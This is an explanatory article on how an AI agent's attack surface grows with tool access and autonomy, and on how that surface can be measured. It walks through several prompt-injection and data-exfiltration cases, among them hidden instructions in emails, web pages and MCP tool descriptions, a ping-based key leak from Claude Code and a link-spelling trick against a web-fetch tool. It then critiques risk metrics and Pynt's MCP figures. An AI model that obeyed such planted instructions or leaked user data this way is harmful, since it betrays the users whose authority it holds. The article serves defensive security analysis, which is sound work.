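# How an AI agent's attack surface grows with its autonomy and tool access, and how to measure it

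## Agents, tools and the question of exposure

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read mail, run a command or send a payment. An outsider who controls some of the material an agent reads may be able to steer its actions. In security engineering, a system's attack surface is the set of points through which an attacker can influence the system or get something out of it.

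Governments assume that this surface grows with an agent's autonomy and tool access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that "every individual component in an agentic AI system widens the attack surface". It released the guidance jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber centres, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), which named autonomy and interconnectedness as sources of new risk. But a wider surface does not necessarily make an agent easier to exploit. It is an empirical question whether exploitation becomes easier in a regular, measurable way as agents get more tools, take longer chains of actions and face fewer human checks.

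### The agent loop

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides the agent loop into four operations: plan, select a tool, execute, and update state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses.

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarize the latest message. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it writes a structured request for the mail-reading tool. An ordinary program around the model runs that request and adds the message's text to the context, the accumulated text from which the model works. The context already holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model then writes either the summary or another tool request. The sequence of tool calls in one task is the action chain.

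Suppose the message contains a sentence asking for a confirmation to be sent to a certain address, and the assistant also has a tool for sending mail. If the model next outputs a request to send the confirmation, the program sends it. Nothing in the bare loop checks whether the instruction came from the user or from the message.

Many tools come ready-made, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the common standard for connecting agents to them. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how a client library turns the model's requests into protocol messages and sends them to an MCP server, a program that matches each request to a tool and returns the result. In the NSA's example, a travel assistant answers one short prompt by finding the nearest international airport, the visa rules and the flights. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28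 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold rise within the year, though downloads only loosely indicate how many agents are running.

Agents also load skills, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when they are relevant to a task. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. According to the standard's site, Agent Skills, a skill needs only one file, with a name, a description and instructions; executable scripts are optional. The mail assistant might get a calendar from an MCP server and a house style for replies from a skill.

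Both kinds of add-on bring text into the context as well as functions. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that already used a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions alone made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages. A new tool can therefore be a new input even before the agent calls it.

### Instructions hidden in data

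In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the ordinary interface. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect case with three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an external source whose content the attacker partly controls. The attacker never has authority over the agent. An attacker who knows the user's email address can attempt an indirect injection against the mail assistant without the access to the user's session that a direct injection requires.

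Greshake and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one mock scenario, a user asked for information about Albert Einstein, and the model retrieved a Wikipedia page containing a comment invisible to ordinary visitors. The comment made the model use its own search tool to fetch a second, larger set of the attacker's instructions.

The mail assistant comes from a public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The contest simulated an assistant and invited people to attack it by email; 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. At the easiest level, the user asked for a summary of the two latest messages, one of which was the attacker's. The attacker won if the assistant called its mail-sending tool with a specified recipient and the word "confirmation". At the hardest level, the attacker's message had to turn up in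 a search about a budget and then get the assistant to send out a profit forecast from a different email. To win, a message had to reach the model, evade any detector that was running and trigger a call with exactly the right arguments. One winning entry reads like ordinary mail, a chatty note from "Nate", who is in trouble with the boss and promises pizza and beer.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers largely fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A parameterised database query sets which part is the command before any outside data arrives, so the database can never run the data as a command. A language model does not separate commands from data in this way, because it predicts the next token (a word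 or fragment of a word) from all the text so far.

Developers label text with tags that mark whether it came from the user or a tool, and they train models to prioritize text according to these labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally distinguish text by these tags or by its style. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the classifiers on text whose style and tag disagreed. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning when they were tagged as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

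Better training may shrink this problem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot guarantee a complete fix while trusted and untrusted text share one internal representation. Suppose that the two kinds of text are equally common. The best possible judge of where a given piece came from, seeing only the model's representation of it, errs with probability

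P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie: 0 if their distributions are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the judge is wrong 1% of the time. An error of zero needs no overlap whatever, and words like "write" and "help" occur in instructions and in data alike.

That argument is conclusive for single words taken out of context. For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without deriving it, and the theorem allows it to be tiny. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee, but the actual rate of successful attacks has to be measured. The proof also does not apply to a policy engine outside the model that decides which tool calls may run.

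### The confused deputy and least privilege

The underlying failure is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data. A confused deputy is a program that somebody tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The compiler had authority from both its user and its own licence, but it had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

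The mail assistant is in much the same position, because it holds the user's authority to send mail and reads text from people who lack that authority. Hardy's remedy was to make every request carry its own permission, so that a user who names a file must also supply the right to write to it. This worked for a compiler because its code could keep the two files apart. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends that system designers plan for the failure by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

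Least privilege limits an agent's exposure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines it as giving each component only the permissions its task needs. David C relays a version for agents, in which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The mail assistant would lose its sending tool when it opened a stranger's message. This would stop the attack even if the model followed the stranger's instructions, but it would also stop the assistant from replying to strangers, which may be much of what the user wanted it for.

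*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. This is harder for an agent, because its task arrives in ordinary language and changes as the work goes on. An agent built for many tasks tends to hold more permissions than any one of them needs. These extra permissions need a safeguard, often a checkpoint where a person or a separate mechanism must approve an action before it runs.

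Human approval checkpoints can miss commands that leak data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for the network command ping. A researcher showed that instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use ping to leak secret keys.

### Surface, exploitability, severity and risk

Discussions of agent security often run four quantities together. Attack surface is the set of points defined above; formal measures of it exist for ordinary software. Exploitability is the probability that a given attacker, with given effort, makes the agent do what the attacker wants. Severity is the damage that one success does. Risk is the expected harm over some period:

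risk = attacks per year × probability of success × damage per success

Surface does not appear in the formula. It matters only through its effect on the other terms.

Suppose that the mail assistant receives 100 hostile messages a year, that 2% of them work and that each success costs $5,000. The risk is $10,000 a year. If its owner connects a weather service, the attack surface grows, since somebody could now tamper with the forecasts. As long as nobody does, the assistant still receives 100 hostile messages a year, and if 2% of them still work, the risk is still $10,000 a year.

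Exploitability can change even when the tools stay the same. Abdelnabi and colleagues generated 500 new attack messages from a catalogue of techniques that had worked in their contest; 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Swapping one model for the other changes the success rate ninefold without changing the attack surface or the severity. Risk changes with the success rate, unless a change in the amount of hostile mail offsets it.

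Severity rises if the assistant moves from a chess club to a finance department. The same messages work equally often, but each success does far more damage, so risk rises here too unless attacks become rarer. Risk can also change on its own, even if the software stays the same. If the owner's address appears on a public list and hostile mail goes from 100 messages a year to 1,000, the risk is ten times as high.

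A flaw can be severe without causing any known harm. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a single email extract a user's data without anyone clicking on anything. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the flaw scored 9.3 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, and there was no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft patched it before the public disclosure. The score measures the flaw's severity, not how often attackers try to exploit it. The lack of evidence of malicious use is only weak evidence that the risk was low, because victims who didn't have to click on anything would have had little to notice.

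Exploitability also depends on how much effort an attack takes. Contestants in LLMail-Inject needed five to six times as many attempts to beat a defence that used a second language model to judge messages as they needed to beat simpler text classifiers. And an attack counts only if the resulting action runs. If the hidden sentence gets the model to write a request to send, but a checkpoint blocks the request, the attacker gains nothing.

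### Three claims to test

The general worry about tools and autonomy is that an agent becomes easier to exploit as it gets more tools, as its chains of actions get longer, and as checkpoints are removed. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

The risk may depend less on how many tools an agent has than on which capabilities it combines. Writing about EchoLeak, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) expects the same kind of data theft wherever a system has access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. On this view, a mail assistant that can only read and summarise lacks the third capability. A sending tool would add it, and forty more tools after that might add little risk. The number of tools would then predict exploitability only because larger sets are more likely to provide all three capabilities. A list of tools may also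 not include every way to send data out. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that loaded automatically in the assistant's answer.

Longer chains of steps can both help and hinder an attacker. An assistant that works through a morning's mail and follows the links reads more untrusted text than one that summarises a single message, and it has more turns in which to act on that text. But an attack that needs several correct steps can fail at any of them, and Abdelnabi and colleagues found end-to-end success hard to achieve in their more complex tasks. They also found that more attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when its context was longer. An experiment on chain length therefore has to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text.

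Removing a checkpoint should increase exposure only to the extent that the checkpoint was stopping attacks. If a person must approve each outgoing message, the hidden sentence has to get past the person as well as the model, but people approve prompts they do not understand. The NSA also warns that an MCP server can often gain new capabilities or data access after a user has approved it, without a new approval request. Autonomy levels, which grade how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving, can make it hard to isolate the effect of checkpoints, because an agent with fewer checkpoints usually also runs for longer.

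Each of these effects is systematic only if its direction holds across models and attackers, which is a demanding condition. Fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but 32% of those from the LLMail-Inject contest did. Changing the attacks alone raised the success rate more than sixfold, which is enough to hide a modest effect of extra tools. Comparisons between products are also unreliable, because a newer agent may have both more tools and a more resistant model.

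A stronger standard is a curve that can be used to predict results for configurations nobody has tested. The rise from 2% to 70% that Ye and colleagues found has the right form, but its horizontal axis is a measurement taken inside the model. The owner of a mail assistant cannot set that measurement, but can set the tools, the step limit and the checkpoints. With a useful curve, the owner could predict the attack success rate with fifty tools, within a margin of error, from the rates measured with five and twenty.

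## How attack surface is defined and counted

To predict attack success from a deployment's settings, an owner needs a number calculated from those settings, and attack surface is the obvious candidate. Security engineers have counted it in ordinary software since the early 2000s, and researchers have begun to count it in agents.

### Microsoft's relative attack surface quotient

Michael Howard of Microsoft devised the relative attack surface quotient (RASQ) to compare versions of Windows. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing count opportunities for attack instead of bugs or published security bulletins, because a bug count misses undiscovered bugs and a bulletin count ignores how a particular machine is set up.

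The quotient covers 20 kinds of feature that attackers are likely to use, including open network sockets, running services, user accounts and scripting engines. Each instance of a feature has a weight, and the score is the total:

RASQ = Σ weight(instance), over every instance of every kind of feature

An open socket adds 1.0 to the attack surface score. A named pipe, a channel between programs that outsiders generally cannot reach over the internet, adds 0.8. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A service that does both adds 2.1, just over two open sockets.

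Howard and colleagues checked the score by following Microsoft's security checklists to switch off services, remove unneeded accounts and tighten file permissions. The score fell from 598.3 to 395.4 for Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, and from 342.2 to 305.1 for Windows 2000. Machines locked down in this way escaped Code Red, a worm that attacked the web server, while many machines running the default Windows 2000 were infected. A lower score therefore meant better security within each version, but not between versions. The locked-down NT 4.0 machine was safe from the worm at 395.4, while the default Windows 2000 machine was exposed at 342.2. The worm depended on one service, but the score also counts every other feature.

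Howard and colleagues warn against reading too much into the total. With equal weights, a machine with ten open sockets and no badly protected files gets the same score as one with ten badly protected files and no open sockets, though they are open to different attacks. They recommend comparing configurations of the same system, one kind of feature at a time, and call comparing Windows with Linux "a big mistake" because the features and the likely attackers both differ.

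### Damage potential and attacker effort

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, replaced the list of Windows features with a general rule. A resource belongs to the attack surface only if an attacker can use it to send data into the system or get data out. Such resources include methods (pieces of code that take input or give output), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). Each resource contributes its damage potential, d, divided by the effort, e, that an attacker must spend to use it:

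attack surface = ( Σ d/e over methods, Σ d/e over channels, Σ d/e over data items )

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges its code runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Suppose an analyst rates administrator privileges at 5, the effort of getting a login at 3, and the effort when no login is needed at 1. A method that runs as administrator then contributes 5/3, or about 1.7, if it requires a login, and 5 if it is open to anyone.

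The result is three totals, and two systems can rank differently depending on which total is compared. When Manadhata and Wing measured two open-source file-transfer servers, Wu-FTPD had the larger total for methods and ProFTPD had the larger total for data, so the owner of a server has to decide which matters more. Manadhata and Wing also measured enterprise software at SAP this way.

Three exploratory studies tested whether the metric was valid. The first asked Linux system administrators whether the metric's components made sense, and the second looked for the same components in Microsoft's security bulletins. The third checked whether patches for known vulnerabilities in Firefox and ProFTPD reduced the measured surface, and most did. The patch study is the closest to a real test because it shows that the metric responds to changes developers make for security reasons, but it does not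 show that attackers break into systems with larger measured surfaces more often.

A system with a smaller attack surface can be less secure. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which removes code an attacker could reach but also removes the protection. The survey also discusses a variant that counts only the parts of the surface that someone has used. This variant helps explain past incidents, but an attacker may use a different part next time.

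### Counting the tools an agent can see

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, count the tools that are visible to an agent at each step of a task. They grade each tool by what it can do:

- Low: it only reads, or its effects stay inside the agent's own working state.
- Medium: it changes the user's data in a way that is reversible or does little damage.
- High: its effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or it transfers something of value.

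When a tool's grade is in doubt, they choose the higher one. They call medium and high tools "risk-bearing" and define three measures. The visible count is the number of risk-bearing tools the agent can see. The unauthorized count is the number of those still awaiting a required authorization, such as a user's confirmation of the recipient. The weighted sum adds up the weights of all visible tools, with 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high.

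Take a mail agent with two tools for reading, a create_draft tool and an update_event tool (both medium), and a send_email tool and a delete_email tool (both high). Its visible count is 4 and its weighted sum is

0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10

Removing the two high-risk tools halves the count, from 4 to 2, and cuts the weighted sum by 80%, from 10 to 2.

Now suppose each of the four risk-bearing tools needs its own authorization. The unauthorized count starts at 4 and drops to 3 when the user confirms a recipient, while the visible count stays at 4. Iyer and Babu require such authorizations to come from a trusted step, never from text the agent has retrieved. Without that rule, a hostile email could mark its own address as a confirmed recipient, and the unauthorized count would fall from 4 to 3, suggesting lower risk when the attack had in fact progressed.

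The weighted sum can also describe a large set of tools. When an agent sees all 100 tools in RiskGate, Iyer and Babu's test environment, the visible count is 26 and the weighted sum is 95, which implies 23 high-risk tools and 3 medium-risk ones. For methods that hide some tools, Iyer and Babu report the average per step. This average can hide a brief exposure, which may be all an attacker needs. For example, an agent that sees no risk-bearing tools for nine steps and ten of them on the tenth has an average visible count of 1.

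### The weights are choices

Iyer and Babu give each high-risk step a weight of 4 because they wanted one high-risk step to count for more than two medium-risk ones. They describe 4 as the smallest whole number that achieves this, but 3 would be enough, since two medium-risk steps add up to 2. They did not estimate the weight from the damage done by real attacks. They use the weights mainly to make their software prefer safer routes to a goal, and they say the exact value hardly matters for that purpose. Values of 3 or 5 gave the same results once they adjusted a second setting to compensate.

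The weight given to a high-risk tool matters if someone uses the sum to compare agents. Suppose one agent has a single high-risk tool and another has four medium-risk tools, each with a weight of 1. If a high-risk tool weighs 3, the second agent has the larger attack surface, by 4 to 3, but if it weighs 5, the first agent does, by 5 to 4. At Iyer and Babu's value of 4, they tie.

Other researchers have chosen other weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) uses 3, 2 and 1 for its highest, middle and lowest tiers of permission. With 15 permissions in the scheme, an agent that holds them all scores 31. If the mail agent's tools are matched to these tiers, the same removal of two tools looks quite different:

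| Tools the mail agent can see | Visible count | Weighted sum (0, 1, 4) | Weighted sum (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Without send_email and delete_email | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reduction | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Depending on the counting method, a vendor could truthfully advertise an 80% or a 50% reduction in attack surface for the same change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sorts tools into four severity classes, caps the contribution of the number of tools at 20, and grades potential harm and autonomy separately. The cap reflects a judgement that, beyond some point, more tools make little difference. That may be right, but an experiment would have to establish it.

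*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) avoids severity weights by measuring the share of unjustified high-risk tools that remain visible to the agent. This is a good measure of how well a filter works, but it poorly reflects how much an agent exposes. An agent with two unjustified high-risk tools, both visible, scores 100%, while one with twenty, ten of them visible, scores 50% despite exposing five times as many.

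### Surfaces beyond the tool list

A list of tools covers only part of an agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun number ten attack surfaces in a diagram of a typical agent, while their table of attack vectors has eight rows:

- prompts and other content
- the indexing of a document collection
- retrieval from that collection
- tools
- APIs and cloud services
- memory
- other agents
- the supply chain

Their text covers the same surfaces under seven headings because indexing and retrieval share one. The number of surfaces depends on how finely someone divides the system, so it is of little use as a score. The list is more useful as a checklist of what to inspect.

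The table also records how long an attack can last, which a tool count does not measure. A hidden instruction in a prompt normally lasts for one session, but a poisoned document stays in the index, a false memory stays in the agent's store, and a compromised software package can return with each update. If the mail agent's platform adds automatic long-term memory, the visible count of risk-bearing tools stays at 4, but a hostile message that arrives today may affect what the agent does next week.

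### Measures from the agent's logs and design

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose measures of what an agent does, which testers compute from logs of its actions. The main one is the Unsafe Action Rate (UAR):

UAR = scenarios with at least one policy-violating action ÷ all scenarios

The UAR resembles the attack success rate, but it covers harmless scenarios as well as attacks, and it counts violations even if they don't help an attacker. For example, deleting the wrong folder during an ordinary clean-up raises the UAR. The UAR also depends on the mix of scenarios. If 10 of 50 hostile scenarios end in a violation, the UAR is 20%. Adding 50 harmless scenarios with no violations lowers it to 10%, though the agent is the same.

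A companion measure, the Policy Adherence Rate, is the share of all executed actions that comply with policy. It can overstate the safety of agents that run for a long time. If an agent commits ten violations over 100 scenarios, its adherence rate is 99% when each scenario takes 10 actions and 99.9% when each takes 100, although the number of violations, and perhaps the amount of harm, is the same. Studies of the effect of longer action chains should therefore report violations per task as well as per action.

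Privilege Escalation Distance (PED) comes from a diagram of the agent instead of its logs. An analyst draws the stages through which information can pass, connects each stage to those it can influence, and finds the shortest route from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min distance(u, p), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions p

In a simple diagram of the mail agent, a stranger's message influences the model, and the model's request triggers send_email, so the distance from message to tool is 2. Adding an approval step on the only route raises the distance to 3. Adding forty more sending tools behind the same approval step would leave the distance at 3 but raise the visible count by 40. One shortcut that bypasses approval would bring the distance back to 2.

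PED is meant to rise with the number of barriers, and it counts every barrier equally unless the analyst gives the connections different weights. A person who approves everything without reading it therefore adds one step, the same as a careful reviewer who stops most attacks. A rule that blocks every outside address has to be treated differently because it removes the connection from the diagram.

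### Combinations, inputs and models

The tool counts don't measure the danger of combining capabilities, which Willison saw in EchoLeak. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a file reader and an email sender, which together let an agent send private files to an outsider. Under Iyer and Babu's weights, an agent with only the email sender scores 4. Adding the file reader lets the agent leak files but leaves the score at 4, because reading has a weight of 0. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their grades do not capture such combinations.

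*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that the attack surface grows with the product of what is added to an agent, not the sum. Routes between tools do multiply this way. An agent with three private data sources and two ways of sending data out has six routes for a leak, and a third way of sending makes nine. The count doesn't measure the probability of a leak, because all nine routes might depend on the model obeying an instruction in an email, and a model that reliably refuses would close them all.

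Giving reading tools a weight of 0 is also a problem because indirect prompt injections enter through what an agent reads. Manadhata and Wing counted the ways into a system as well as the ways out, but Iyer and Babu's measures mostly count what an agent could do after somebody has misled it. A mail agent that accepts messages from anyone scores 10, the same as one that accepts them only from five colleagues, although a stranger can write directly only to the first.

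Dehghantanha and Homayoun's Retrieval Risk Score covers this missing side. Each document the agent retrieves is graded by its source and by whether it contains wording that resembles instructions. The score is the average of these grades, weighted by how heavily the agent relies on each document. This helps, but averaging is a doubtful choice because one hostile message may be all an attacker needs. If one message of ten is hostile and graded 1, and the other nine are graded 0, the score is only 0.1 when the agent relies on all ten equally.

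The agent measures also leave out the attacker's effort, which is the denominator in Manadhata and Wing's formula. Much of the effort in attacking an agent goes into getting past the model. Nine times as many of the LLMail-Inject test messages worked against GPT-5.4-mini as against GPT-5.2, but the mail agent's weighted sum is 10 with either model. An analyst could divide each tool's weight by a measured effort, but this would require attack tests on the particular model, so the count would no longer come from the configuration alone.

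### What a count can rank

Counts are most reliable when one agent's tools are a subset of another's and everything else is the same. The six-tool mail agent can do everything the four-tool version can and more, so it scores higher under any positive weights, and the argument about 3, 4 or 5 does not arise. The main exception is a tool that protects the agent. A tool that quarantines suspicious messages changes the user's data and would probably earn a medium grade, so removing it would lower the score while making attacks easier.

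A count is useful for reviewing changes to an agent. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a structured record of each agent version that lists its tools, reachable data, approvals, credentials and memory. Before release, a team can compare this record with the previous version's. If an update adds an unannounced delete_email tool, the weighted sum rises by 4, and a reviewer can ask why. The paper distinguishes this task from benchmarking, which measures how an agent behaves under selected conditions.

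Rankings are much weaker when the tool sets merely overlap, because the order may then depend on the weights. They are weaker still when the agents have different models or sources of input. Even a correct ranking has no natural scale, so an agent with a score of 10 is not necessarily five times as easy to exploit as one with a score of 2. *ICAR, a categorical framework to connect vulnerability, threat and asset managements* (2023) likewise warns against treating the attack surface of an ordinary information system as a measure of risk.

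The mail agent shows why no formula based on the scores alone could predict attack success. Removing send_email and delete_email lowers the weighted sum from 10 to 2. If the platform enforces the new tool list, attacks that need send_email always fail, whatever their earlier success rate. An attacker who wants to move a meeting can still target update_event and may succeed as often as before.

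## What probability theory predicts as agents gain tools and steps

The probability that an agent can be exploited cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising in proportion to the number of tools. How it rises depends on what an attack requires. One weak tool may be enough, or the attacker may need two capabilities together, and any attack must get through several stages before it does harm.

### When one exposure is enough

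Suppose that each of an agent's n tools gives an attacker a way in with probability p, and that the tools fail independently. The attacker gets nowhere only if every tool holds, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one way in is therefore

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, this comes to 1% for one tool, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Each new tool adds less than the one before, because an attacker may already have a way in through another tool.

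The formula also applies to steps. If 1% of the messages and web pages an agent reads are hostile, an agent that reads twenty of them has an 18% chance of encountering at least one attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same arithmetic to agents that hand tasks to one another. If 8% of handoffs include a request for more authority than the sender has, and nothing checks these requests, the chance that the last agent has too much authority is 34% after five handoffs. A check that blocks 95% of the excessive requests would cut that chance to 2%. The input percentages are illustrative, not measured.

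However, each additional step that the attack itself requires makes it less likely to succeed. If an attack needs five correct actions in a row and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

### When harm needs a combination

An outsider can do little harm through an agent unless their text reaches it and the agent can act on that text. Suppose, then, that harm requires at least one MCP server that takes untrusted input and at least one that offers a sensitive action, such as sending data out or running code. Let u be the share of servers that take untrusted input, s the share that offer a sensitive action, and b the share that do both.

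An agent with n randomly chosen servers is safe if none of them takes untrusted input, which has probability (1 − u)^n. It is also safe if none offers a sensitive action, which has probability (1 − s)^n. Adding these two probabilities counts twice the cases in which both ingredients are missing. A single server lacks both with probability 1 − u − s + b, so the chance that the agent has both ingredients is

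P(n) = 1 − (1 − u)^n − (1 − s)^n + (1 − u − s + b)^n

If 20% of servers take untrusted input, another 20% offer a sensitive action and none does both, the chance that an agent has both is 0% with one server, 8% with two, 19% with three and 79% with ten. The third server adds more than the second, which never happens with independent exposures. An experimenter who adds tools one at a time could therefore in principle tell the two patterns apart by whether the early increases grow or shrink.

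### The chance that one attack succeeds

The combination formula gives the chance that an agent has the makings of an attack. Whether a particular attack works is a longer question, and the answer is a product:

P(success) = P(agent meets the injection) × P(it follows it) × P(it has the needed tool) × P(nothing stops the action)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the last factor is the probability that an action the agent attempts is not blocked. Suppose half of the hostile messages reach the mail assistant's context, the model follows 10% of those, the sending tool is always available, and a checkpoint lets 40% of the resulting requests through. The attack success rate is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.4, or 2%.

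Removing the checkpoint would raise the rate from 2% to 5%. With a more resistant model that follows only 0.1% of injections, it would raise the rate from 0.02% to 0.05%. The new rate is 2.5 times as high as the old one in both cases, but the increase is 3 percentage points in the first and 0.03 in the second. If the rate is the product of these factors, a setting should change it by the same ratio in different models, but only when the other factors stay the same.

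How much a new tool changes the product depends on what the tool does and which tools the agent already has. For attacks that need to send something, adding a sending tool raises the third factor from 0 to 1, and adding a second one leaves it at 1. A tool that reads web pages may raise the first factor. Only experiments can show whether a long list of tools also makes the model more likely to follow an injection.

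### Pynt's figures for 281 MCP servers

The best-known growth figures come from Pynt (2025), a company that sells security products for MCP. Its co-founder Golan Yosef examined 281 popular MCP servers to see whether each exposed a sensitive capability and whether it processed input from an untrusted source. Pynt reported that 72% exposed a sensitive capability, 13% processed untrusted input and 9% did both. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef labels 9% of single servers "high-risk", compared with 52% of sets of three and 92% of sets of ten.

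Yosef did not disclose the formula behind the growth, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that gives the figures for two and five servers as well. The formulas above can be tried against all five points:

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent exposures, p = 9% | Combination, u = 13%, s = 72% | Combination, u = 22%, s = 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
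| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | over 71% | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | about 92% | 61% | 75% | 92% |

Assuming independent exposures gives values far below Pynt's published curve, and so does the combination formula with the shares as Pynt states them. With s at 72%, u would have to be about 23%, rather than 13%, to come near the curve. The 72% and 13% are probably the shares of servers with *only* that trait. Adding the 9% with both traits gives 81% and 22%, and the formula then reproduces every published point.

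One of Pynt's statements is therefore probably wrong. If 13% of servers take untrusted input in total, as the announcement says, the figure for ten servers should be 75%. If 92% is right, then 22% of servers take untrusted input, not 13%.

The close fit also suggests that the figures for two or more servers were calculated for random sets of servers, although Pynt's announcement says that 52% of three-server systems "were found to be at high risk", as if from a survey of real installations. People do not choose servers at random. A developer who wants an assistant to answer email from company files will pick the dangerous pair, while a firm that connects ten internal databases may never add an untrusted source.

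The figures give the chance that both ingredients are present. They don't account for whether anyone attacks, whether the model follows the attacker's instructions, or whether a checkpoint blocks the action. But VentureBeat reported that ten plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation" and that the threat "compounds exponentially". Pynt encouraged the first error by calling the 9% for a single server an "exploitation risk" in its announcement. The claim of exponential growth is false for the published numbers, in which the second server adds 27 percentage points, the third adds 16, and the last five add about 4 each.

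Pynt did carry out some attacks. In one, a web-scraping tool fetched an attacker's HTML, and the agent passed it to a tool that ran it as commands. Security Boulevard's *Code Execution Through Email* (2025) describes another, in which a Gmail message made Claude run code through a second server. The first attempts failed, so the author had Claude analyse each failure and rewrite the email until one worked. Both ingredients were present from the start, so Pynt's measure would have put this setup at 100% even while the attacks were failing. The demonstrations show that the combination can be dangerous, but they don't give a success rate.

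The curve may be irrelevant to a particular owner. Sensitive capabilities are so common among these servers that the curve mostly measures how soon a random set of them includes a source of untrusted input. A mail assistant has such a source from the start, because strangers can write to it. If it can also send mail, it has both untrusted input and a sensitive capability before its owner adds any servers.

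### The lethal trifecta

Pynt's two traits cover many kinds of harm. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) focuses on data theft. Its trifecta is the combination behind EchoLeak: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison advises never letting one agent have all three.

A third required ingredient makes the curve start more slowly. If each ingredient occurs independently in 20% of tools, the chance of having all three is

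P(n) = (1 − 0.8^n)^3

or about 1% with one tool, 12% with three and 71% with ten. But real tools often bundle the ingredients. Willison points to GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may write, read private code repositories, and publish text where an attacker could see it. One server was enough. MCP makes things worse, in Willison's view, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor is then in a position to see the combination.

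Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying. Removing an ingredient instead sets a factor in the product to zero. The easiest ingredient to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes this approach. As Willison (2026) describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, it limits outbound network requests without trying to keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads.

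It is hard to be sure that the factor is zero. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web-fetching tool to exact addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, to prevent attackers from making it visit addresses containing stolen data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, leading to further pages of links, and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the name. The sequence of page visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links. Assuming that the earlier design gave the agent no way to send data out would have made the combination formula's result wrong.

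### The Agents Rule of Two

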